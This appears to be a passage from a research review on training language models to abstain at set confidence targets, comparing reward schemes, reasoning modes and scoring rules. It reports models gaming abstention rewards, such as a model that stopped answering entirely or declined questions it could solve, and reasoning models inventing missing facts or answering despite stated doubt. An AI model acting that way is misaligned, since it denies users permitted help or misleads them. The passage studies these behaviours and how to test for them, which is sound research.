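*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm generates a group of replies, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four replies are right and two are wrong. With a target of 50 percent, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the model learns from values of +1 and −1. With a target of 90 percent, the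 rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the values are again +1 and −1. The division removes the difference between the targets. That difference remains only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties at high targets could then have dominated training, so they gradually shrank all rewards at those targets during training. At a given target, this multiplies every reward by the same number, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

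A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained on 30,000 questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 10 to 90 percent, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent target. On difficult AIME problems, raising the target reduced wrong answers much faster than right ones.

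The method worked badly on SimpleQA Verified. Across targets from 0 to 90 percent, the larger, 30-billion-parameter model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, which implies that it was right on about 9 percent of the questions it answered. With ordinary training, the average shortfall was 37.2 points. The new method still roughly halved the points lost to errors, but it must have done so by making the model answer fewer questions rather than choose them better. He and colleagues suggest that a model has less room to control its accuracy on such questions when it lacks the knowledge to answer them. But a model that lacks the facts should still decline nearly all of these questions when its target is 90 percent.

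Applying a threshold outside the model is still a serious alternative. In the same study, a method that trains the model to state its confidence and lets a program decide whether to answer scored better at 4 billion parameters and worse at 30 billion, averaged over the benchmarks. An outside threshold can also fail when the questions change. Moon calibrated one on the trivia test TriviaQA, but on PopQA, at a threshold of 75 percent, it scored worse than never answering.

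### Reasoning models

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tests 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model declines to give a definite answer.

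The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24 percent lower on average after reasoning training. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

Most runs were limited to 4,000 tokens, which might have truncated some reasoning before the model could abstain. But a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and generally lowered abstention further, so truncation is unlikely to be the main cause. The grader model agreed with human labels on 88 percent of a sample, so small differences could be due to grading errors. The tests gave no points for abstaining, so they show the models' default behavior.

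Results on newer models are mixed. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with and without its reasoning mode. At high penalties, reasoning raised the adjusted net score from −0.80 to −0.61 and lowered average confidence from 85 to 76 percent. But the model's decisions matched its stated confidence only 12 percent of the time with reasoning, compared with 18 percent without it. The model mostly kept answering, even though its lower confidence meant it should have abstained more often. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63 percent of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini declined under 3 percent, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model reluctant to abstain.

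If a reasoning mode answers more readily, which mode looks better can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a model's short mode gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. On the same questions, its reasoning mode gets 58 right and 32 wrong, abstains on 4 and runs out of tokens on 6.

| Scoring rule | Short mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Count non-answers as wrong | 50 | 58 |
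| Leave non-answers out | 71% | 64% |
| Rerun truncated replies with more tokens; 3 come out right | 50 | 61 |
| Subtract one point per wrong answer | 30 | 26 |
| Subtract one point per wrong answer or truncation | 30 | 20 |
| Tell both modes to guess, without a penalty | 56 | 59 |

The last row assumes that the short mode guesses 6 of its 30 declined questions correctly and the reasoning mode 1 of its 4. The reasoning mode's lead then falls from 8 points to 3, so most of that lead came from attempting more questions. The reasoning mode gives 8 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones, so the two modes tie if each wrong answer loses two-thirds of a point.

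*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) penalizes truncations, as in the fifth row. It counts empty and truncated direct replies as errors, so at a threshold of 85 percent each one loses 0.85 points, while an abstention loses none. This makes the comparison between modes depend even more on the token budget.

### Abstaining for points

If scoring rewards abstention, a model could learn to decline whenever a question looks hard or a prompt mentions a penalty, whether or not it knows the answer. Its benchmark score might rise while it became less useful.

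*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows an extreme form of this. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with different penalties for wrong answers. It initially got about 70 percent of the problems it answered right, so answering raised its average score if the penalty was below 2.34. With penalties below that level, it kept answering. At four times that level, answering would raise it only if accuracy was above 90 percent. The model reached 77 to 80 percent, then stopped answering during training. By then it could presumably solve some of the easier problems more than 90 percent of the time, so the best policy would have been to keep answering those.

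Moon ran into similar problems when trying to train abstention. An OLMo model trained at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold, but only 17 percent at 30 percent, a looser threshold it wasn't trained on. At 75 percent it answered about 1 percent of questions, and it declined nearly all those that the original model had answered correctly with high estimated confidence. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt brought the share answered back above 90 percent.

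The trained model also chose which questions to answer no better than a rule based on how often other models got them right. It seems to have learned which questions are generally hard rather than which ones it could answer itself. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, which scored above zero at the 75 percent threshold, though it had not been trained on that threshold. The Qwen model also learned something about which questions it could answer itself, but Moon trained only one copy of it.

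GPT-5-mini's result on SimpleQA is evidence against the worry for at least one widely used model. It abstained even though the prompt didn't mention points, and mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Someone who only wants fewer false statements may not care whether the habit came from training for points.

A developer could settle this for a particular model by testing copies from before and after abstention training on new subjects. Some prompts would include thresholds not used in training, others would reword the rule, and others would leave out scoring. After every abstention, the developer would ask for a guess and check whether the earlier copy had answered correctly, since training might have made the guesses worse. If the earlier copy usually got the declined questions wrong, and the pattern held for prompts without scoring, the model would have learned something useful outside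 the test. If the model declined many questions it could have answered, or stopped abstaining when the wording changed, the higher score would mostly reflect the training.
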